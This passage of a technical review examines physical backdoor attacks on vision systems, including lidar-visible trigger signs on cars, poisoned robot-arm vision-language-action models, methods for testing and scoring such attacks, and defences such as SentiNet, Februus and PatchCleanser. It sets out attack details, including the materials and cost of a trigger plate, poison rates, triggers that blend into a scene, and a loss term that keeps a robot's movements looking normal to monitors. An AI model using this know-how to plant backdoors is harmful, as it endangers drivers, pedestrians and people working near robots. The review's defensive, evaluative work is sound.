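Patel and colleagues show a real weakness in learning from data collected on the road, but their set-up favours the attacker. The billboards have to change in time with the traffic lights throughout data collection, and someone reviewing the footage might find the fish suspicious. The classifier also seems to have received the whole camera image. A system that first crops the image to the traffic light would remove most of the billboard. It is unknown whether the attack would work on a real street.

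### A coating that lidar can read

Many test vehicles also carry lidar, which returns a cloud of points, each with a position and an intensity that depends on how well the surface reflects the laser. The material of a lidar trigger therefore matters more than its colours. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues simulate that material so that the poisoned point clouds match what a real object will later return.

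The attacker poisons a public dataset and knows only the laser's wavelength, usually 905 nanometres. A shiny surface returns a strong signal when it faces the sensor but reflects the beam elsewhere at other angles. A rough, matt surface scatters light in all directions, so some of it returns to the sensor from almost any angle. Chaturvedi and colleagues scored materials on both kinds of reflection, with 80% of the weight on the matt kind, and chose titanium dioxide, a common white pigment. They painted it on an 8-by-12-inch metal plate disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign, which cost less than $10. They put the sign on a car's rear window, where it stands out because glass returns few laser points.

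A standard formula for rough surfaces, the Oren–Nayar model, gives the matt reflection as

$$R = \frac{\rho}{\pi}\Big(A + B\,\max(0, \cos\Delta\phi)\,\sin\alpha\,\tan\beta\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of light the surface reflects, $A$ and $B$ depend on its roughness, and the other symbols are angles between the laser, the surface and the sensor. The attacker cannot know these angles in advance, so Chaturvedi and colleagues average over them. The average of $\max(0, \cos\Delta\phi)$ over a full circle is $1/\pi$. If the light returns at the same angle at which it arrived, $\sin\alpha\tan\beta$ becomes $\sin^2\theta/\cos\theta$, and its weighted average over all directions is

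$$\frac{\int_0^{\pi/2} \frac{\sin^2\theta}{\cos\theta}\,\cos\theta\,\sin\theta\,d\theta}{\int_0^{\pi/2}\sin\theta\,\cos\theta\,d\theta} = \frac{2/3}{1/2} = \frac{4}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R \approx \frac{\rho}{\pi}\Big(A + \frac{4B}{3\pi}\Big)$$

This is expectation over transformation, worked out by hand before training starts. The simulation also puts fewer points on the plate as it gets farther away. At twice the distance, the plate has half as many points in each direction, or a quarter as many overall, down to a fixed minimum.

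Chaturvedi and colleagues trained four detectors on the public KITTI driving dataset and tested them on about 500 real recordings from a lidar and a camera. The main attack shrinks the box that a detector draws around the car, and the reported success rate is the proportion by which the box shrinks, not the share of attempts that worked. The rate averaged 93.50% over the four detectors, which corresponds to a box about a fifteenth of the proper size. Two earlier lidar attacks, adapted to the same sign, shrank boxes by 34% to 50% on the three detectors that use lidar alone. In a separate test, one of these three detectors missed the car altogether 95.33% of the time. The attack was no weaker on the fourth detector, which combines lidar with a camera (95.91%), although the attacker had left the training photographs unchanged.

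The tests on this fourth detector suggest that the optics matter less than the paper implies. The attack scored 95.91% with intensities from the formula, 91.83% with random intensities, and 79.59% with a wrong constant intensity. An attacker who ignored the formula and chose intensities at random would have lost only about 4 points.

Material did matter for the real object. Copper reached 78.43%, but bare aluminium reached only 37.25%, less than the 46–51% for paper versions of the sign. The results for paper signs deserved more attention, because if an ordinary paper sign shrinks the box by about half, a parent's genuine "Baby on Board" sign might do the same. A comparison with a car that has no sign would show how much of that shrinkage is the detector's usual error.

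### Robot arms: simulation and hardware

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. To poison one, an attacker adds demonstrations in which the trigger is present and the robot does something other than what the instruction says. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on three such models in simulation and tried some of the attacks on a real seven-joint Franka arm.

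Their own attack, BackdoorVLA, is meant to make the robot carry out a whole task of the attacker's choice. The trigger is an object in the scene together with the word "magic" in the instruction, and the attacker poisons 4% of the demonstrations. In simulation, the robot completed the attacker's task in 58.4% of trials on average. The average was 46.2% with the object alone and 66.7% with the word alone, so adding the object to the word made the attack less successful. Results with the object alone also depended heavily on the tasks, ranging on one model from 98.9% on one benchmark to 5.3% on another.

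The real arm ran a single model, $\pi_0$-fast. This table sets its results beside the simulated results for the same model. TabVLA is an older backdoor that makes the gripper open, and TMA is an evasion attack with a printed patch:

| Attack | What counts as success | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorVLA, object and word | robot completes the attacker's task | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| TabVLA, visual trigger | robot stops working on its task | 94.0% | 20.0% |
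| TMA, printed patch | robot fails its own task | 24.8% | 42.5% |

TabVLA lost most of its effect on the real arm, although the trigger there was a blue cube instead of a red dot. BackdoorVLA seems to have lost none, but it combined a cube with a spoken or typed word, which does not have to pass through a camera and may account for most of the effect. Its real-arm test did not measure the effect of the cube alone.

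The patch may have done even less than its result suggests, because the arm often fails without an attack. The model with BackdoorVLA failed its normal task in 40% of real trials with no trigger present. If the model in the patch test was about as reliable, its failure rate of 42.5% means the patch did almost nothing. BackdoorVLA did well by comparison, since the arm completed the attacker's task nearly as often as its owner's. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary failures make the results of attacks that only disrupt a task harder to interpret.

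*GoBA* (2025) also uses physical objects to start a task the attacker has chosen. A cube or a toy on a workbench is conspicuous, so *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses triggers that belong in the scene, such as an upturned cup, an open drawer or a bystander wearing a watch. The attacker fine-tunes an openly available model and publishes the result. An, Luo and colleagues report high success in simulation and on a real Franka arm.

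FlowHijack targets a model that produces smooth movements by starting from random noise $\varepsilon$ and moving it step by step towards an action $A$. At time $\tau$, between 0 and 1, the partly finished action is $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$, and the network has learned the direction in which to move it. When the trigger is present, the attack corrupts this direction, but only for $\tau$ up to 0.4. An extra loss term keeps the speed of the corrupted steps close to normal, so that the arm does not jerk in a way that a monitor could detect. The attacker can freeze the arm in one pose or shift its movements slightly so that it keeps missing what it reaches for.

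An and colleagues argue that the later steps amplify the early error. That is not guaranteed. For a single correct action, the ideal direction at any point is

$$\frac{A - A^\tau}{1 - \tau}$$

which leads straight back to $A$, however far off course the early steps went. The attack can work only if the network carries the false direction over into the later steps, or if several actions are plausible and the early steps decide between them. Both are likely enough in a real network, but the success then comes from how the network generalises, not from the arithmetic of the steps.

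*State Backdoor* (2026) uses the robot arm's starting position as the trigger instead of a visible object. A visible object has to stay in view, work under different light and angles, and look innocent to the people in the room. Many of these models also receive the arm's position as a set of numbers from its sensors. Changes in light and camera angle don't affect those numbers, and a slightly unusual starting pose adds no object for people to notice. Cleaning up the camera image would not stop the attack. However, the attacker needs some way to set the pose, and has to choose one that the arm rarely takes up in normal use.

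### Has it happened outside research?

No one appears to have publicly documented a physical backdoor in a deployed vision system. Researchers planted all the backdoors described here in their own copies of models. The tests on commercial cars described earlier used evasion attacks.

This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A single missed pedestrian looks like any other detector error. To recognise a backdoor, investigators would have to suspect a trigger, have access to the model, and recreate the scene with and without the trigger, which few accident inquiries would do.

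Such attacks may also really be rare. Most of the detector and robot attacks with strong physical results need control of the training, or at least of a model the victim downloads. Someone with that much access to a company usually has simpler ways to do damage. The umbrella attack is the exception that should worry a company most, because it needs only a dishonest labeller and about 1,800 changed images.

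## Building and scoring a physical test

Reported physical success rates run from 0% to 100%, partly because researchers ran their tests differently. Anyone testing their own system has to decide which attacker to imitate, what to photograph and what to compare the result with. Photographs are slow to collect, so the tester also has to decide whether edited or generated images can replace some of them.

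### Fixing the attacker and the conditions

Before taking any pictures, the tester should write down how many training images the attacker can add or change, who assigns the labels, and who runs the training. The tester should describe the victim's setup in the same detail, including which layers the victim retrains and which augmentation the software applies. The tester should also note whether the trigger has to work for one source class or for anyone who carries it.

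The test conditions should match those where the camera will be installed. If people approach a door from 1 to 6 metres away, in daylight and under lamps, the test photographs should cover that range and go through the same cropping, resizing and compression as in the real system. A few photographs from outside the range help to find where the attack stops working.

The test should not include photographs that were used to make the poisons. The main results of Dao and colleagues broke this rule, although an earlier version of their study scored only a held-out half of the photographs. Even a random split is a weak separation, because two pictures taken seconds apart can land on opposite sides. It is safer to split by session, so that the test photographs come from a different day and place. A claim that the trigger works for new people, or with another pair of the same sunglasses, requires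 a test that includes them.

### Counting the poisons

In the sunglasses test by Dao and colleagues, the attacker poisoned 30 images. The target person had about 300 training images and the whole training set about 10,300, so the same attack has two poison rates:

$$\frac{30}{300} = 10\% \text{ of the target class} \qquad\qquad \frac{30}{10{,}300} \approx 0.29\% \text{ of the dataset}$$

If a dirty-label attacker adds 30 images instead of changing existing ones, the target class's folder grows to 330 images, and 9.1% of them are poisoned.

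The two rates can differ much more. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1% of a face dataset that contains about 500,000 photographs of 10,575 people. That is about 5,000 poisons, while the average person has 47 photographs. Unless the target had far more photographs than average, the poisons outnumbered the target's genuine photographs by about a hundred to one. A test report should therefore give the number of poisons and both percentages.

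### A clean model as the control

The tester also needs to show the same photographs to a second model, trained in the same way but without poisons. In one experiment, Dao and colleagues chose a target person who wore black eyeglasses in most photographs. A clean ResNet50 already labelled another volunteer as this person in 26.21% of the photographs in which the volunteer wore sunglasses. When the researchers added 12 correctly labelled photographs of the target in sunglasses to the training set, the rate rose to 75.21%. Without the clean model, a tester would attribute the full 75.21% to the attack, which raised the rate by only 49 percentage points.

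The researchers also tested whether the eyeglasses caused the error. A model trained with 23 added photographs made the error 61.54% of the time. When they removed the 34 target photographs whose features were closest to those of the volunteer in sunglasses, the rate fell to 5.98%. Removing 34 at random instead gave a rate of 69.96%. Because 5.98% is well below the clean model's rate, the 34 closest photographs probably included ordinary eyeglasses pictures as well as the added ones.

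The control also includes photographs taken from the same positions without the trigger, as in the road-sign tests by Eykholt and colleagues.

### Pasted triggers and photographed ones

Pasting a picture of sunglasses onto existing photos of faces would save most of the photography, and Wenger and colleagues found that it works. They photographed sunglasses and a bandana against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them onto clean pictures. Models trained on these poisons responded to the real objects about as often as to the pasted ones, in tests that poisoned up to 40% of the whole training set.

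Dao and colleagues found a large gap. These are success rates on photographs of the real objects, in per cent, for models trained on mislabelled poisons:

| Trigger | Pasted, last layer retrained | Photographed, last layer retrained | Pasted, whole network retrained | Photographed, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 72.7 | 99.3 | 17.3 | 99.5 |
| Fake beard | 85.7 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 100.0 |
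| Tennis ball | 72.6 | 89.9 | 26.6 | 73.0 |
| Phone | 35.0 | 77.9 | 1.2 | 56.4 |

Both teams fitted the pasted sunglasses to the face, so placement does not explain their disagreement about sunglasses. Placement may have mattered for the tennis ball and the phone, which Dao and colleagues pasted at random positions.

The victim's training explains much more. With the same kind of pasted sunglasses, the attack's success rate fell from 72.7% to 17.3% when the victim retrained the whole network instead of the last layer. Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last two layers, which is close to the easier case for the attacker. Layers that learned from real faces probably respond similarly to worn and pasted sunglasses. A fully retrained network may instead learn the sharp edge of the pasted cut-out, which real sunglasses don't have. Wenger and colleagues' data augmentation would also make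 such details less reliable.

The poison rate probably accounts for some of the rest. In most of their tests, Wenger and colleagues added about 143 poisons, or 25% of the training set. Dao and colleagues added 30, or 0.29%. Neither team varied the poison rate and the amount of retraining together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

Training images with a pasted-in trigger can plant a backdoor that a real object activates, at least when the victim keeps most of a pre-trained network and there are many poisoned images. If a test with 30 such images shows no effect, that is only weak evidence about what 30 images with a photographed trigger would do.

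### Photographs that already exist

Public datasets contain many pictures in which a possible trigger appears beside other objects. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022, also titled *Natural Backdoor Datasets*) presents a tool to find them. The tool draws a graph in which each point is a kind of object, and the line between two points shows how many pictures contain both. A good trigger has strong links to many other objects. In the Open Images collection, for example, jeans appear with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses.

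The tool picks a set of objects that are linked to the trigger but seldom appear together, because a picture with both a guitar and an umbrella, for example, would have no single correct label. If the trigger is jeans, the researcher then gives the target label to the pictures that contain jeans and uses the rest as clean data. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept only datasets with at least 200 clean and 50 poisoned pictures per class.

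With three triggers from Open Images and 20% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 68% of the time on average. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. When the researchers skipped the step that keeps the classes apart, success fell to 63% and clean accuracy to 58%. A clean model never gave the target label to pictures with triggers.

These are real photographs from many cameras and places, so there is no gap between edited and real images. But the tester cannot choose the distance, the angle or the pair of jeans, and 68% is well below the rates for most objects that volunteers wore on their faces. Labels are another weakness, because unlabelled jeans will end up in the clean data. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues excluded triggers such as hands because they would activate the backdoor by accident. Jeans would also activate it by accident on most streets,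 so these datasets are more useful for research on defences than for imitating a plausible attack.

### Triggers from generative models

Wang, Chen and colleagues automated the editing. A language model suggests objects that suit the dataset, an image-editing model adds one to each picture, and a vision-language model checks that the object is there and looks natural. If the check fails, the program tries again. They call the added object a VSSC trigger, after the four properties in their paper's title.

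Yang, La and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets*, extended the approach. Their suggestion step looks at the pictures as well as the class names, and they also generate whole images from text, for someone who has no dataset to edit. They tested the models on photographs from seven phones and a camera. These are success rates on ResNet-18, in per cent, with poison rates for the whole dataset:

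| Training images | Trigger | Poison rate | Success on edited or generated images | Success on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, Wang, Chen and colleagues | red flower | 5 | 95.7 | 65.0 |
| Edited, Wang, Chen and colleagues | nuts | 5 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Edited, Yang and colleagues | tennis ball | 5 | 76.8 | 80.5 |
| Edited, Yang and colleagues | book | 5 | 75.6 | 66.5 |
| Generated, Yang and colleagues | tennis ball | 10 | 88.0 | 91.5 |
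| Generated, Yang and colleagues | book | 10 | 96.9 | 57.8 |

The gap ranges from zero to about 39 points. Yang and colleagues plausibly suggest that it varies because tennis balls look much the same everywhere, while books differ in colour and thickness.

The tennis-ball results somewhat overstate the attack's success, though. The target class was "dog", and 164 of the 606 photographs with a tennis ball showed dogs. All the published rates for this trigger fit a test of 601 photographs, so the dogs must have been among them. A dog labelled "dog" is not a successful attack. If the model recognised all the dogs, the 80.5% success rate falls to about 73% for the other four classes. Testers should leave the target class out of the attacked photographs.

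Models trained entirely on generated images were much less accurate on real photographs. With the tennis ball at a 10% poison rate, clean accuracy was 99.6% on generated images and 58.4% on real photographs. Nobody would deploy a model that inaccurate, so its attack success rate is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a deployed model. With edited images, clean accuracy on real photographs was about 80%.

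A generated trigger can look real to people even when a network responds to it differently from the real object. Wang, Chen and colleagues asked 40 people to tell edited dog harnesses from real ones, and the participants were wrong 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But the harness backdoor succeeded on 89.7% of edited images and only 61% of photographs with a real harness.

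Printing the edited images did not reveal the gap either. When the researchers photographed prints of images containing the generated red flower, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 65% for a real flower. This test included the effects of printing and photographing, but the flower still came from the editing model. Raising the poison rate from 5% to 30% made more difference, bringing success with real objects to between 81% and 89% on ResNet-18.

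The same printing test shows why clean photographs matter. WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, had a success rate of 76.2% after printing, but the model recognised only a third of the clean prints. The model may therefore have given the target label to almost any printed picture, whether or not the trigger survived.

The gap also depends on the task. When the attack aimed to make objects disappear, an object detector missed 97.6% of them in images edited to include a generated beach ball and 98.6% in photographs with a real ball. When the attack aimed to relabel the objects, success fell from 84.8% in edited images to 73.8% in photographs. Generated images are therefore useful for making poisons and for comparing many triggers with little effort, but the final score has to come from photographs of the real object.

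### Lookalikes, and other people with the trigger

Lookalike objects can set off a backdoor by accident, and so can other people who wear the trigger itself. Dao and colleagues measured both effects for clean-label attacks on face recognition. They chose three lookalikes for each trigger, varying features such as colour, size and shape, and photographed the other volunteers wearing the real trigger.

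They then tried to make the backdoor more selective by adding a repel term to the attacker's loss:

$$N\sum_{x \in \tilde D_s} \ell(F_\theta(x), y_t) \;+\; \sum_{i \ne s}\;\sum_{x \in \tilde D_i}\big[\ell(F_\theta(x), y_i) - \ell(F_\theta(x), y_t)\big]$$

Here $\tilde D_s$ holds photographs of the source person with the trigger, $\tilde D_i$ holds those of person $i$, and $N$ is the number of classes. The first sum pulls the source person towards the target label. The second rewards the model for giving everyone else their own label and for staying away from the target's. The results were, in per cent:

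| Trigger | Loss | Attack success | Source person with a lookalike | Other people with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | original | 98.7 | 50.8 | 12.5 |
| Fake beard | with repel term | 98.7 | 49.7 | 3.9 |
| Sunglasses | original | 97.5 | 0.7 | 13.9 |
| Sunglasses | with repel term | 97.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The bigger risk for the attacker is that other people will activate the backdoor. If 20 employees a day walked past the camera in these sunglasses, a rate of 13.9% would produce about three false identifications a day. The repel term would reduce this to one every two days, but it requires the attacker to collect photographs of other people wearing the trigger.

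The repel term hardly changed the response to lookalikes, which is unsurprising because it contains no photographs of them. The difference between the beard and the sunglasses is harder to interpret because each trigger had a different source and target person, and Dao and colleagues describe their choice of lookalikes as subjective. Eyeglasses in the clean data may also have made the sunglasses trigger more selective, as they did for Wenger and colleagues.

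Lookalikes can also help a defender, because an inspector who suspects that a beard is the trigger can find the backdoor using a similar beard. The rates at which these objects cause misidentification should be compared with a clean model's, since sunglasses hide the eyes and make some people harder to tell apart even without an attack.

### How much a hundred photographs can establish

Suppose an attack succeeds in 82 of 100 independent photographs. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion, gives the range of true success rates that fit this result:

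$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.82$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval is about 73% to 88%. Wang, Chen and colleagues used 100 photographs per trigger, so their success rates of 65% for the red flower and 61% for the harness are too close to show that the flower is the better trigger. If an attack fails in all 100 photographs, the upper limit on its success rate is still almost 4%.

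The range widens when the tester divides the photographs by condition. Three distances, three angles and two kinds of light make 18 combinations, with five or six photographs each. Five successes out of six are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A tester who cares most about one position, such as where people stop in front of a gate, should take most of the photographs there.

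Frames from one video do not count as independent photographs. If each clip has $m$ frames and $\rho$ is the correlation between frames of the same clip, $n$ frames are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent photographs. Ten clips of 100 frames make 1,000 frames. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 1,000/50.5, or about 20 photographs, and a success rate of 82% would then have a range of roughly 61% to 93%. Twenty pictures of one volunteer in one room have the same problem. When the correlation is unknown, the tester can calculate a success rate for each clip or session and look at how much those rates differ.

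None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs, and another run on the same poisons can give a different backdoor. In three trials by Dao and colleagues with pasted sunglasses and a retrained last layer, the mean was 72.7% and the standard deviation was 18.5 points. Several training runs would also show whether a surprising jump reported by Wang, Chen and colleagues is real. On VGG19-BN, success with real nuts and strawberries rose from 75% and 72% at a 20% poison rate to 100% for both at 30%, while ResNet-18 reached only 81% and 83%.

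The results should also include failures, sorted by distance, angle, light, wearer and training run. For each photograph in which the attack failed, the tester should record whether the model gave the true label or a wrong label other than the target. At an access gate, the true label means the attacker was recognised, while another wrong label may still let the attacker in under a different name.

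## Defences against physical attacks on finished models, and their use against triggers

Most defences against printed patches and stickers assume that the model has not been tampered with. Some train the network on attacked images, some search each incoming picture for a suspicious region, and some cover parts of the picture to hide the patch. A backdoored model violates that assumption because its weights already link the trigger to the attacker's label. Whether a defence still helps depends on how much it relies on the model's training and how much it relies on predictions made from pixels the attacker has not changed.

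### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to raise its loss, is a standard defence against faint evasion patterns. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether it also protects against the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues and the road-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. They added both to the images digitally, so the patterns did not have to still work when photographed.

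Adversarial training and randomised smoothing gave poor protection. The most robust face model, trained against changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel, identified under 40% of faces correctly under strong attacks. Its accuracy on clean faces was below 70%, about 20 percentage points lower than the original model's. On 40 stop signs, the best adversarially trained model had under 50% accuracy against the stronger attacks. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label, had slightly above 60% accuracy on the signs but under 20% on the faces.

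The same models resisted faint changes to the whole image much better. Wu and colleagues therefore blame a mismatch, since frames and stickers change a few pixels by a lot, while the training had prepared the models for many pixels changing a little. They proposed training against a rectangle instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{r,\,\delta} \; \ell\big(F_\theta((1-r)\odot x + r \odot \delta),\, y\big)$$

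Here $r$ is 1 inside a rectangle of fixed size and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\delta$ can contain any colours. The search picks the position and content that do the most harm. The paper reports that models trained this way were far more robust to the physical attacks than conventionally trained ones. An attacker who knows the size of the rectangle can still use a bigger object.

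### What adversarial training does to a planted trigger

Adversarial training on poisoned data has two opposite effects on the backdoor. The method looks for changes to each training image that cause an error, then trains the network to give the image's label despite them. A poisoned image carries the attacker's label, so the method looks for changes that make the trigger fail, and training on them makes the backdoor more robust. For a clean image, if the network has begun to learn the trigger, adding the trigger is one change that causes an error. Training then teaches the network to keep the true label when the trigger is present.

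Adversarial training can weaken a backdoor only if its search for perturbations can produce something like the trigger. A limit of 8 out of 255 per pixel is too small to produce black sunglasses on a pale face. A search over rectangles the size of a sticky note could reproduce the yellow note used by Gu and colleagues, but not a bandana. If the search can't produce the trigger, training doesn't push the network to unlearn it. Training against faint changes may even help the attacker, because it makes the network rely less on subtle features and more on large, bold ones.

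Experiments have found that adversarial training can make models either more or less vulnerable to backdoors. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several earlier studies as finding that models hardened against some evasion attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that, with the usual limit on the change to each pixel during training, the backdoor's success rate rose as the limit increased up to 12 out of 255. Training against small spatial distortions instead worked against some backdoors but not well against Blended, whose trigger is a faint overlay.

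The results in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) suggest the opposite. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor succeeded every time after ordinary training and never after adversarial training. At higher poison rates, it still succeeded at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. This is apparently because the adversarially trained model did not fit the attacker's labels. It misclassified 2% of its training images without poisoning and 7% with it, and the five-point increase matches the share of poisoned images. An owner who saw training error rise like this would have a reason to inspect the images that the model could not fit.

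These studies used digital triggers, so their results don't show what happens with a worn object. The first thing to check is probably how large the trigger is compared with the changes used in training. A tester should also compare the model with one trained the same way on clean data, since hardened models can have weaknesses that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched five adversarially trained ImageNet models for small patterns that act like triggers without any poisoning, and found one that worked on 60% of images in one of the stronger models.

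### Finding a suspicious region and trying it elsewhere

A patch that works in any scene has to dominate the model's decision, which also makes it easier to find. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, used this to detect patches and triggers with the same procedure:

1. The software computes a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to the predicted label, using a method called Grad-CAM.
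2. It also classifies separate segments of the picture to find other likely labels, and removes from the first map any areas that support those labels as well.
3. It pastes the remaining region onto about 100 clean images and counts how many of them receive the suspicious label.
4. It pastes random noise of the same shape onto those images and records the model's confidence. If noise disrupts the model too, the region may simply be hiding the objects.
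5. It compares both numbers with those for clean pictures and raises an alarm if they are unusual.

On a face model with a digital trigger, SentiNet caught 99.2% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% of clean images. It did much worse on the stop-sign detector that Gu and colleagues had backdoored with a flower, where it caught 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues think the detector's heat maps were too coarse to separate the flower from the sign.

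SentiNet's physical test placed a printed evasion patch beside a banana, similar to the original demonstration by Brown and colleagues. SentiNet flagged the patch in 93.7% of 541 video frames and raised false alarms in 9.8% of 610 frames without it. The frames come from one small scene, so they are weak evidence for other settings. Chou and colleagues estimate that efficient software would take about 2.5 seconds to check each image, which suits an access gate better than a moving car.

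An attacker who knows about SentiNet can try to hide the patch from the heat map. Chou and colleagues could redraw the map almost at will by changing the whole image, but changes confined to the patch altered the map only near the patch. Making the patch less prominent on the map also made it fool the model less often. These findings on patches may not carry over to backdoors, because an attacker who controls the training can shape how the model responds to the trigger as well as the trigger itself.

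The pasting test also relies on the trigger working on anyone. If a trigger works only on one employee, pasting that employee's sunglasses onto images of a hundred other people may cause few errors, and the test may miss it. Zhao and colleagues' umbrella trigger would also be hard to test this way, because it depends on how a person and an umbrella are arranged.

### Removing the region and painting over it

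*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the suspicious region from an image before classifying it, because a car cannot stop and wait whenever a detector raises an alarm. The method computes a Grad-CAM heat map, cuts out every area above a threshold, and fills the hole with a generative network trained to restore missing parts of pictures. The backdoored model then classifies the repaired image. Blanking out the region without restoring it lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

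Doan and colleagues tested Februus on models that classify small photographs, German and Belgian road signs, and faces. In each case, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0.25% or less. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.1 points on faces and by 1.65 points on German signs, the largest drop. The full process took between 6 and 30 milliseconds per image. The triggers looked like real objects, such as a sticky note or a tattoo, but the team added them digitally.

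They also attacked the defence in several ways:

- They trained a backdoored model with a penalty for showing the trigger on the heat map. A strong penalty reduced both the model's accuracy and the backdoor's success, and average confidence fell below 20%, which an owner could notice.
- They used several triggers and triggers in separate pieces. Success after repair stayed below 0.4%.
- They enlarged the trigger to a quarter of the image. The backdoor succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy on the repaired signs fell to 80.61%.
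- They limited the trigger to 50 of the 170 people in the face dataset. Success after repair was still 15.24%, by far the best result for the attacker.

A bandana would probably have an effect similar to the large trigger's. Februus might remove it, but the restoration network would have to invent a mouth and chin, which would be of little use for identifying the person. Small triggers at the edge of the picture could cause a different failure. On the earring models of Wenger and colleagues, the heat maps stayed on the face, so Februus would have cut out part of the face and left the earring in place.

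Februus also needs careful tuning. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) found that its results depended greatly on the threshold and on which layer produced the heat map. A higher threshold removed less of the picture, which preserved clean accuracy but usually let more attacks through. The test replaced Februus's generative network with a simpler repair function, so it is not a fair measure of the original system. The sensitivity is still a concern because an owner has to choose the settings without knowing the trigger. According to Abbasi and colleagues, defences built for compact patches can fail completely against blended triggers or triggers that vary between images.

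In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) introduced TRIM, which finds and removes triggers without access to the model's internals or any clean images. It stores a description of each trigger so that it can recognise it next time. They tested TRIM on blended, scattered and multiple triggers and on triggers of different sizes, and reported attack success as low as 1.16% and clean accuracy as high as 87.87%. These are best results, possibly from different tests, so they don't show what an owner should expect on average.

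### Covering the patch wherever it is

All of these defences could fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's label for certain images. Certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images for which the proof works, is a lower limit on accuracy under attack from such patches, even if the attacker knows the defence and the model's weights.

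PatchGuard, from 2021, used networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the picture, so a small patch can corrupt only a few features. The defence then masks suspicious ones. This limit on corruption doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so it should also apply to a small trigger. But such networks are not very accurate. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that PatchGuard's best version correctly classified 54.6% of clean ImageNet pictures and certified 26.0% against a square patch covering 2% of the image.

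PatchCleanser masks the picture itself, so it works with any classifier. With a vision transformer, it reached 83.9% clean accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model, and certified 62.1% against the same patch. It uses a set of masks such that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the patch is, and works as follows:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
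2. If they don't, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Keep it in place, and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all of these two-mask images receive the same label as the first mask alone, return that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

For a patch $p$ pixels wide and masks placed $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be at least $p + s - 1$ pixels wide, or a patch could lie where no single mask covers all of it.

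### Double masking on a six-by-six stop sign

For example, a backdoored model might read a 6-by-6-pixel picture of a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a 2-by-2 trigger on it. If the masks start 2 pixels apart, each must be $2 + 2 - 1 = 3$ pixels wide. They cover columns 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6, with the last mask shifted back to fit the picture. Any two neighbouring columns lie within one of these bands. Using the same bands for the rows gives nine masks.

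Suppose the trigger is on rows 3–4 and columns 5–6. Only the mask over rows 3–5 and columns 4–6 hides all of it. The first round might give these labels:

| Mask position | Columns 1–3 | Columns 3–5 | Columns 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–3 | speed limit | speed limit | yield |
| Rows 3–5 | speed limit | speed limit | stop |
| Rows 4–6 | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit |

The top-right mask hides half of the trigger, which in this example makes the model output a third label, "yield". The program keeps that mask and adds each of the nine masks in turn. One of them hides the whole trigger, and the label changes to "stop". Because the nine labels do not agree, the program rejects "yield".

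The program then keeps the mask that gave "stop" and adds each of the nine masks again in turn, so the trigger is hidden in every image. If the model can read a clean stop sign with any two masks over it, all nine labels are "stop", and the program returns "stop" even though seven of the nine first-round labels were "speed limit".

To certify this sign in advance, the owner takes a clean photograph of it and runs the model with each mask alone and with each pair of masks, which gives $9 + 36 = 45$ predictions. If all 45 are "stop", no 2-by-2 trigger can change the result.

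### Does the proof depend on how the model was trained?

Let $x$ be the clean image, $y$ its true label, and $x'$ the same image with a trigger on it. Let $F$ be the model and $M$ the set of masks, where each mask $m$ is 0 inside the covered square and 1 elsewhere. Xiang and colleagues assume that some mask $m^*$ in $M$ hides the whole trigger, and that the model has what they call two-mask correctness:

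$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in M$$

The two masks may be the same one, so this includes single masks. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Once $m^*$ is in place, nothing of the trigger remains, so $x' \odot m^* = x \odot m^*$.
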